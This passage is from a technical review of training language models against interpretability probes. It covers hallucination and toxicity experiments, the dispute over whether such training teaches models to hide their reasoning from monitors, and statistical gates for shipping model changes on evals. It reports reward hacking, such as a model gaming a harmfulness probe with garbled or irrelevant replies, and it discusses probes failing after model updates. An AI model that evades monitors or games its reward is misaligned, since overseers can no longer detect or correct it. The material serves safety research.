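4. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections. The grade becomes the reward.

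The original Gemma also scores each reply on whether it is legible and on topic, and the reward is the product of these two scores and the probe's score. To write a good retraction, the model only has to admit a specific error, which is easier than supplying the right fact, so training also steers the mix towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the trained model's text, and the reward probes score the copy's activations rather than the trained model's own. The trained model can therefore earn a higher reward only by writing different text.

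After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. At this stage, the system samples 32 replies for each flagged claim, uses the reward probes to choose one, and inserts it into the answer before Gemma continues. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
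| Inserted corrections make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual false claims | 13 |

Someone who ran the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points. Much of the rest doesn't depend on training. According to Goodfire's summary, inserting the untrained model's corrections reduces later errors by 24.9 points. The trained model achieved a 31% reduction when its corrections were kept out of the running text, and the untrained model did about as well with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections. Roughly half of the headline figure is therefore available without reinforcement learning.

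The monitoring probes are also the main limit on the system. They flagged 56% of the trained model's false claims. Gemma corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%, so it handled about a third of all its false claims properly. About one in seven flags was on a claim that Gemini rated as supported.

The saving is much clearer. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search throughout would have cost an estimated $344,000.

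### Whether the probes survived

Prasad and colleagues tested whether training had degraded the reward probes by using them to choose among 32 replies, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model. Gemini judged the chosen replies correct about equally often in both cases. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations.

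The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The frozen copy removed any direct incentive to change the representations, so the design should produce roughly the stability observed. This doesn't show that the representations would remain stable under training on the model's own activations. The comparison also used a single seed, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

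Other checks tested for cheating that would show in the text. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, so it was not avoiding false claims just by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

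The weakest point is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, with the same prompts and tools. If Gemma had learned to write corrections that Gemini wrongly accepts, neither the reward nor the evaluation would reveal it. The researchers audited some grades by hand, which limits this risk but doesn't replace an independent grader.

This reward held up, while the Countdown one collapsed. The two projects differ in model size, probes and safeguards, so no single difference can explain the result. One plausible reason is that Gemma always had an easy honest option, which was to retract a claim it was unsure of. The Countdown model had to get the arithmetic right, which was much harder than adopting a confident style.

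### Toxicity, harmfulness and honesty

An earlier study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), tested probe-based training on a problem where a text classifier already works well. Gemma-3-1B without safety training wrote five responses to each of a set of toxic online comments, and a probe picked the least and most toxic response to each. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. This training pressure falls between filtering with a probe and using it as a reward, because the probe scored only the original model's responses.

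They compared this with pairs chosen by a text classifier. After training, they tested *held-out* probes, which they had fitted before training but not used in it, and *retrained* probes, which they fitted to the finished model. The original model's responses were toxic 23% of the time.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
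| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, the probes lasted better when a probe had chosen the training pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features that probes use because they help it tell the pairs apart. The evidence for this is thin because they ran one seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. The gap between 11% and 14% is therefore only three responses, and a rarely toxic model produces few toxic examples for estimating an AUROC.

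They also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments while differentiating through a frozen probe to penalise toxicity. The penalty barely improved the model's behaviour. Toxic responses rose from 22% to 38% without it and to 35% with it. It also did little harm to monitoring, since the AUROC of the probes used in training fell only slightly, from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, and retraining the probes mostly restored it.

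*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a stronger version, with probes as the only alignment signal. With frozen probes, the training loss on harmfulness fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, compliance with those requests fell substantially. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

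The harmfulness results also have a Goodhart problem. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of responses were outright refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were garbled text. The probe's score penalised only harmful content, so training did not favour clear refusals over irrelevant or garbled answers. The more honest model, however, stayed coherent and challenged false premises directly.

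Probes fitted to the models after training had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the original models' figures. The trained models therefore still distinguish harmful text from harmless text when they process it. However, the main test used labelled texts from the same collection as the probes' training data, not the models' own new responses. A monitor would have to recognise the harmful responses that the trained model still produces, and those may look different from the labelled texts.

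### Four positions on training against internals

Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability tools out of training so that they can serve as an independent test of the finished model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named training on such tools "the most forbidden technique", arguing that it teaches a model to hide its reasoning from the tools developers need to detect misbehaviour.

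Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, takes seriously the concern about losing an independent test, but argued in February 2026 that researchers should find out how often this happens. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no principled reason to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Using internals might even let developers base rewards on things that outputs don't reveal, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching. He also questions how much would be lost, since nobody yet has a lie detector he would trust as a final test. He is warier of probes that developers keep refitting during training, because this could make the model hard to probe at all. The Zurich and Tübingen results are evidence against that fear, at least for short training runs on small models.

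Steven Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about ordinary language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he defends a different design, based on a theory of the human brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even far away, so the brain's reward must depend on an internal belief. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain learns beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants, while prediction errors update beliefs, so the reward can't directly corrupt the beliefs it depends on. Byrnes concedes that a deceptive plan that escaped detection would still be rewarded and become more common. Goodfire's frozen copy resembles this separation in that the reward can't alter the activations that the probes score. But the model being trained doesn't learn beliefs and desires separately, and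 any text that wrongly gets a high grade would still be rewarded and become more common.

Others think the outcome depends on whether the misbehaviour or the signal is easier to change. Training will probably hide the signal if the model can do this without impairing its reasoning and the misbehaviour earns a high reward. It will probably change the behaviour if honest behaviour is easy to learn and the probe reads something the model needs. Nanda similarly argues that training follows the easiest path. Taufeeque and colleagues provide some support, since they obtained honest models by making both the probe penalty and the penalty for departing from the original model large enough. This position fits the mixed evidence best, but it's hard to use in advance because developers rarely know how robust a probe is until they have trained against it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*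 therefore recommends that developers always keep some measures out of training, and choose ones that are unlikely to fail when the probe does.

### An experiment that could separate them

The four positions make different predictions, so a large enough experiment could decide between them:

1. Before training, set aside several probes fitted on different data and at different layers. Don't use them for anything, including the choice of checkpoint.
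2. Train matched copies of a model, with several seeds each. Some receive a reward from a frozen probe, some from a probe that the researchers keep refitting, and some from no probe. Repeat this at several strengths of reward.
3. Have people, or a grader that had no part in labelling the training data, judge the copies' behaviour.
4. Test the set-aside probes, and newly fitted ones, on the copies' own responses.
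5. Run the same exact audits before and after training, patching or ablating what the probes read.

The copies trained without a probe are essential because ordinary training can also make probes fail. In one experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, reinforcement learning on a coding task lowered the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even though the reward included no probe. A new probe fitted to that task still had an AUROC of 1.00.

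If Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky are right, the set-aside probes will lose more accuracy in the copies with a probe reward, and the loss will grow with the strength of the reward while the misbehaviour continues. If Nanda's worry is justified, newly fitted probes will fail most often in the copies whose probe was refitted throughout. Byrnes's argument implies less damage when the reward can't affect the representations that the probe reads. If the outcome depends on relative robustness, it will vary with the task, and retracting doubtful claims should be safer than solving arithmetic puzzles.

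The exact audits check whether the model still uses the information that the probes read. Yeung and Ramaswamy began testing this by steering along their probe's direction before and after training. At one steering strength, the probe's direction raised accuracy by 2 points more than a random direction did before training, and by 8 points more after. They conclude that training had made the direction causal, but with only 97 test cases, an 8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

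Estimating the trial-level association takes many training runs, just as estimating it in medicine takes many drug trials. In both Countdown runs, the probe's score rose and accuracy fell, while in Goodfire's experiment both the rewards and the model's factual accuracy improved. We can't predict from a few runs on unrelated tasks which pattern the next run will follow.

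## Deciding releases on a proxy

Companies with online products routinely test changes on their users, so some already have a log of past trials, which probe training lacks. Teams building products on language models usually score a change with an *eval*, a set of tasks on which a judge (often another language model) grades the product's output. An *A/B test* is slower because it randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks when an eval is enough to release a change without an A/B test, and applies trial-level association, the standard from drug trials, to these products.

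### Accurate grades and a wrong comparison

His running example is a customer support agent. The eval measures whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly. The outcome is whether the problem stays resolved for seven days, with no handover to a human and no further contact.

Teams usually validate an eval by checking that the judge agrees with people on single replies. That agreement can be high while the comparison between two versions comes out backwards. Suppose that 63% of the old version's replies are good and 65% of the new version's. The judge fails 95% of bad replies from either version. It passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, because the new style differs from what it usually rewards. The two pass rates are

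$$0.63 \times 0.90 + 0.37 \times 0.05 = 58.55\%, \qquad 0.65 \times 0.87 + 0.35 \times 0.05 = 58.30\%.$$

The judge is right about roughly nine in ten replies from each version, yet it measures a real gain of 2 points as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding tasks reduces the random error in this estimate but doesn't correct the bias. A judge with the same error rates on both versions would have measured a gain of 1.7 points.

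Even perfect grading would not show whether better replies change what customers do. Schultzberg proves that a proxy can pass Prentice's test inside every experiment yet have no trial-level association, and that the reverse is also possible. Let $T$ be 1 for users who get the new version, $S$ a user's proxy value, and $Y$ the user's outcome.

For the first half of the proof, let experiment $i$ follow

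$$S = \delta_i T + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = b_i S + \text{noise}.$$

The version affects the outcome only through the proxy, so Prentice's main condition holds in every experiment. Let $\delta_i$ be 1 or 2, let $c_i$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of $\delta_i$, and set $b_i = c_i/\delta_i$. The effect on the proxy is $\delta_i$ and the effect on the outcome is $b_i\delta_i = c_i$. Every change improves the proxy, but about half of the changes harm users, and the size of the improvement does not help predict which ones.

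For the second half, let $S = \delta_i T + \text{noise}$ and $Y = \delta_i T + \text{separate noise}$. In every experiment, the effect on $S$ equals the effect on $Y$, so the proxy's effect predicts the outcome's perfectly. But a single user's $S$ is only a noisy reading of $\delta_i T$, so among users with the same $S$, the version still predicts $Y$, and Prentice's condition fails.

### A reversal at Meta

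The first kind of failure also happens in practice. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that Meta trained to predict, from a conversation with an AI assistant, whether the user would return within six hours. They ran each candidate assistant on a fixed set of 4,832 conversations and averaged the classifier's scores. They then compared the difference in average score between the candidate and the current assistant with the result of a randomised experiment on user engagement.

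They also built a composite of the classifier's score and three other features known before launch, including whether the candidate is in a higher or lower capability tier than the current model. They fixed the composite's formula, then tested it on later experiments. The table covers the last eight experiments, which contained 113 comparisons.

| Comparison | Method | Confident calls | Correct | Wrong direction |
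|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Classifier | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Different tiers (35) | Composite | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Same tier (78) | Classifier | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Same tier (78) | Composite | 42 | 25 | 0 |

The remaining calls were on changes that had no significant effect in the experiment. In the five experiments before these, the classifier got the direction wrong in all 22 comparisons between tiers.

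The tier label accounted for almost all of this correction. When Li and colleagues at Meta removed it, the reversal came back. For changes within a tier, which are harder to judge, the composite made only two more correct calls than the classifier, a difference that could be due to chance. The team therefore uses the composite to decide which candidates to test first, and still relies on the experiment for the launch decision.

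### The ship, test or kill rule

Let $\tau_S$ be a change's true effect on the eval and $\tau_Y$ its true effect on the outcome. The team observes only $X$, the measured eval effect. Schultzberg's gate has three possible results:

- *Ship* if the probability that $\tau_Y \le 0$, given $X$, is at most $\alpha$.
- *Kill* if the probability that $\tau_Y > 0$, given $X$, is at most $\alpha$.
- *Test* the change on users otherwise.

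To calculate these probabilities, he assumes that the pair $(\tau_S, \tau_Y)$ follows a bivariate normal distribution across all changes of one kind, past and future. The means are $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$, the variances $\Omega_{SS}$ and $\Omega_{YY}$, and the covariance $\Omega_{SY}$, which is positive. If the eval's measurement error has variance $\sigma_S^2$, then a measured effect $x$ implies that $\tau_Y$ is normal with mean and variance

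$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS} + \sigma_S^2}(x - \mu_S), \qquad v = \Omega_{YY} - \frac{\Omega_{SY}^2}{\Omega_{SS} + \sigma_S^2}.$$

The team ships when $m(x)$ is at least $z\sqrt{v}$, where $z$ is the normal quantile for the chosen risk (1.645 for 5%). Solving for $x$ gives the threshold

$$s^* = \mu_S + (z\sqrt{v} - \mu_Y)\,\frac{\Omega_{SS} + \sigma_S^2}{\Omega_{SY}}.$$

This is a version of the surrogate threshold effect from medicine.

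In the support example, the average change raises the eval by 0.5 percentage points and the resolution rate by 0.05. The variances are 4 and 0.09, the true trial-level R-squared is 0.6, and the eval has a standard error of 1 point. The covariance is then $\sqrt{0.6 \times 4 \times 0.09} = 0.465$. Each extra point on the eval predicts $0.465/5 = 0.093$ points of resolution, and the remaining variance is $0.09 - 0.216/5 = 0.0468$, a standard deviation of 0.216. At a 5% risk,

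$$s^* = 0.5 + \frac{1.645 \times 0.2163 - 0.05}{0.09295} \approx 3.79.$$

A measured gain of 2 points still leaves a 19% chance that the change does no good or does harm. The team drops the change if the measured gain is below −3.87 points.

With these numbers, the team ships 7.1% of changes, rejects 2.5% and still has to test the other 90%. A perfectly precise eval would lower the threshold only to 2.76 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the imperfect relationship between the eval and the outcome it predicts. If R-squared were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the threshold would be 2.35 points and the team could decide 31% of changes without testing them. If it were 0.3, the team could decide fewer than 1% that way.

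### Noise in the log of past changes

The team has to estimate those variances from past launches, where it measured both effects with error. In the example, a typical A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, so its error variance of 0.09 is as large as the true variance between changes. Independent errors inflate both variances and leave the covariance alone. The observed R-squared is therefore

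$$\frac{\Omega_{SY}^2}{(\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2)(\Omega_{YY}+\sigma_Y^2)} = \frac{0.216}{5 \times 0.18} = 0.24,$$

well short of the true 0.6. A team could easily discard a useful eval because of this.

A team can correct for measurement noise by subtracting the known error variances from the observed ones. A team that instead treated all the scatter as real would set its threshold at about 6.5 points and ship fewer than one change in 200. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate of R-squared was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected one was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

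Skipping the correction wastes A/B tests, but other mistakes put users at risk. If the team measures the eval and the outcome on the same user sessions, their errors tend to be correlated, and the correction leaves this shared error in the covariance. With an error correlation of 0.5, the estimated R-squared was 0.98 when the true value was 0.6. A log of only changes that had passed an earlier eval can also produce an estimate of 1.

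Mixing different kinds of change is just as dangerous. Suppose the eval can't predict which prompt edits or which model swaps help users, but model swaps raise both the eval score and the outcome more on average than prompt edits do. The pooled data then show a relationship that neither group has, and in one of Schultzberg's constructions the pooled R-squared is 0.81. The Meta tiers show that such groups exist, although there the classifier's differences between groups had the wrong sign. Schultzberg recommends defining the class of changes before looking at the data, but that doesn't help if the groups are unknown. When he let a fifth of the simulated changes follow a weaker relationship, the estimated R-squared was nearly right, but 26% of the shipped changes were harmful or useless, when the limit was 10%.

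A gate can also fail when the normal model is correct but the log is too short. In simulations with 100 past changes and a 5% limit on bad ships, the average rate was 3.3%, but one log in five produced a gate that exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, about one log in 17 did.

### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, 183 tests remained. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

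Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise should have reduced the observed R-squared by only about a third. After correcting for noise, R-squared was still only 0.023. At a 10% risk limit, the shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the gate sent every change to an A/B test.

The experiment is a useful check that the gate defaults to testing when the eval is uninformative, but it was an easy case because a headline can attract clicks by withholding what the article is about. Because the gate shipped nothing, the experiment gives no evidence on whether the gate's 10% limit would hold for real launches.

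### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, avoid the need for a long history by collecting a few trusted labels for each new version:

1. An inexpensive judge model scores every response.
2. A trusted source, the *oracle*, labels a random sample of the current version's responses, typically 5% to 25%.
3. The researchers fit a function $f$ that converts judge scores $S$ into expected labels. They can also adjust it for length, since judges tend to favour long answers.
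4. They apply $f$ to the new version's responses and average the results.
5. The oracle labels 50 to 200 of the new version's responses, and the researchers test whether the average error, $Y - f(S)$, is zero. If it isn't, they refit $f$ or decline to report a value.

The final estimate also adds the average error on the labelled responses, as the difference estimator does. The confidence interval allows for the uncertainty in $f$, which made up about 90% of the variance when the oracle had labelled 5% of 1,000 responses.

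The test used 4,961 user prompts and five versions: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a copy with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a version that gave deliberately poor answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which costs 16 times as much, was the oracle. With 5% of the largest sample labelled, the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all sample sizes and label shares, it ranked an average of 94% of pairs correctly.

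The ranking result is less impressive than it sounds, because the raw judge scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly and four of the ten pairs include the deliberately poor version, which is easy to recognise. The labels helped much more in estimating each version's quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, they cut the typical error from 0.083 to about 0.023. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time never did with raw scores, but did about 95% of the time with the full method.

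The fitted function failed on the deliberately poor version, overrating it by 0.31. The audit in step 5 detected this error, and on a coding benchmark it also detected that GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 0.065. Landesberg and Narayan also tried to do without new responses by reweighting the old version's responses according to how likely the new version was to write them. Those estimates ordered only 37% to 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The old version rarely wrote responses typical of the new one, and the probabilities needed for the weights were unreliable.

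A version can pass the audit and still be biased. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 100 labels would miss a bias of 0.02 about five times in six. The average can also hide errors that cancel between groups of users.

The two methods suit different targets. Landesberg and Narayan's method works when someone can label a response by reading it, as an expert can judge whether an answer is dangerous. It can't replace an A/B test of whether customers come back within a week, because nobody knows that before launch. Their experiment used another language model as the oracle, so it didn't test user outcomes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users change their prompts in response to a new model, so the version that does best on a fixed set of prompts may lose the live test.

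### How a gate hides its own errors

Before a team starts using Schultzberg's gate, it measures how every change in its log affects both the eval and the outcome. Afterwards, it measures the outcome only for the changes it tests. In the support example with a 5% limit, those are the changes with measured eval effects between −3.87 and 3.79 points. The team gets no outcome data on the changes it ships without testing, even though those changes can harm users.

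No statistical method can recover this information from the remaining tests. If we take any data consistent with the normal model, keep everything below the shipping threshold, and replace the outcomes above it with others of which a share $r$ are harmful, the team's observations are the same for every $r$ from 0 to 1. No analysis of those observations can therefore distinguish a gate that is always right from one that is always wrong.

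This is a practical worry because teams will look for changes that score well, which creates Goodhart pressure. Schultzberg simulated a gate with a 10% risk limit. In the simulation, eval gains beyond 2 points began to lower the outcome from the seventh period on. The rate of bad ships rose to 31%, or about six harmful changes per period. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

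He then had the team run A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it shipped. These audits detected the problem in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 periods. They can run alongside the release, so they need not delay it. In the support example with a 10% limit, shipped changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. A single A/B test has a standard error of 0.3, which is too large to tell whether a particular change was harmful. Averaging over twenty audited changes would reduce the standard error to about 0.09, small enough to notice if most of the benefit had disappeared.

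### How many random audits

The calculation is simpler when each audit gives a clear answer, as when an expert reads a response that a filter let through. If a share $p$ of such responses are misses, the chance of finding none in $n$ random audits is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

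A company needs about 3,000 audits without a miss to show with 95% confidence that at most 1 response in 1,000 is a miss. A limit of 1 in 100 takes about 300 audits, and *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives the same figure. If one of the $n$ audits finds a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 audits.

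This bounds the share of allowed responses that are harmful, but it barely constrains the share of harmful responses that the gate allows. In the earlier example, 100 exchanges in a million were harmful and the gate missed 10 of them. Three thousand clean audits would only show that the gate missed fewer than 1,000 per million, which was already certain because only 100 per million were harmful. Showing that it misses at most 10 per million would take about 300,000 clean audits.

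Choosing which cases to audit more carefully helps only if the company has some idea where the misses are. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that, without such knowledge, the number of labels must grow roughly in proportion to the size of the unchecked pool divided by the number of misses to rule out. If misses tend to score just below the threshold, the company can use the weighted sampling described earlier to concentrate on those cases, but an attack that fools the probe completely will have one of the lowest scores, far from the threshold.

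The audits also have to sample the decisions the company makes. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* describes two predictive models with error rates of 24.7% and 25.2% on random cases. When the researchers used each model to pick the best candidate from a pool, one never failed and the other always did. A team that chooses the highest-scoring of 20 training runs should therefore audit the winners, since a random sample of all the runs could miss errors that appear only among the winners.

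### An interpretability version

The same rule could in principle decide whether a retrained model needs a full causal analysis. The sketch below is this reference's own construction, and nobody has tested it. Suppose a company has a probe for harmful requests and wants to know whether retraining has weakened the mechanism behind its model's refusals. For the exact audit, it patches activations from harmless requests into harmful ones and measures how far the model's tendency to refuse falls. Write $D(M)$ for the average fall in model $M$, and $P(M)$ for the probe's average score on a fixed set of harmful requests. For a change that turns $M$ into $M'$, the two effects are

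$$\tau_S = P(M') - P(M), \qquad \tau_Y = D(M') - D(M).$$

The company would then proceed as follows:

1. Define the class of changes in advance, such as fine-tuning runs that start from one base model and use one training method.
2. Measure both effects for many past changes, on separate prompts so that their errors are independent.
3. Subtract the error variances, fit the normal model and calculate the two thresholds.
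4. For each new change, measure only $\tau_S$, then accept the change, reject it or run the exact audit.
5. Run the exact audit on a random share of the accepted changes.

Acceptance would mean only that patching would probably not find a weaker mechanism. It wouldn't show that the model is safe, and any redundancy that patching misses would remain hidden.

The first obstacle is the shortage of comparable changes. A hundred past changes are barely enough for Schultzberg's gate, and companies release only a few models a year. They could use experimental fine-tuning runs instead, but checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs. The nearest evidence comes from Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned four models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*.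 They measured how far internal directions for concepts such as refusal and sycophancy moved, and found correlations with changes in behaviour on benchmarks, the strongest being 0.95. This is encouraging for the general idea, but they didn't test whether the movement predicts the results of patching.

Exact audits also take enough compute to undermine the scheme. A product team can fit its gate to past A/B tests, which it ran anyway to make its decisions. An interpretability team would have to run 100 exact audits to fit the gate. With the numbers from the support example, the gate would then let the team skip the audit for about 10% of changes, so it would take more than 1,000 further changes to skip as many audits as the team ran to fit the gate. Even at an R-squared of 0.9, it would take about 320, before counting the random audits. If an audit covers only a few components, the company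 should run it every time. The gate could save compute overall only for broad surveys, such as patching 10,000 components on 1,000 prompts, which takes ten million forward passes.

Finally, a new model may differ from those in the log in ways that affect how well the probe works. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan trained probes on two open models and tested them unchanged after updates to the models. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Newly fitted probes recovered most of the loss, so the models still contained the information in a somewhat different form. A lower probe score after fine-tuning could therefore mean either that the model has got worse or that the probe no longer fits it.

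A probe's false positive rate can change substantially while its AUROC stays nearly the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with later public versions. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 cases. Subtracting the change in score on harmless prompts would remove a shift common to all prompts, but they found that the spread of the scores also changed.

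Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the target false positive rate in the nine first-phase cases, without new labels. The interpretability gate has no equivalent shortcut because its thresholds depend on how changes in the probe's score relate to changes in the patching results. After moving to a new base model, the company would need new exact audits to re-estimate that relationship.
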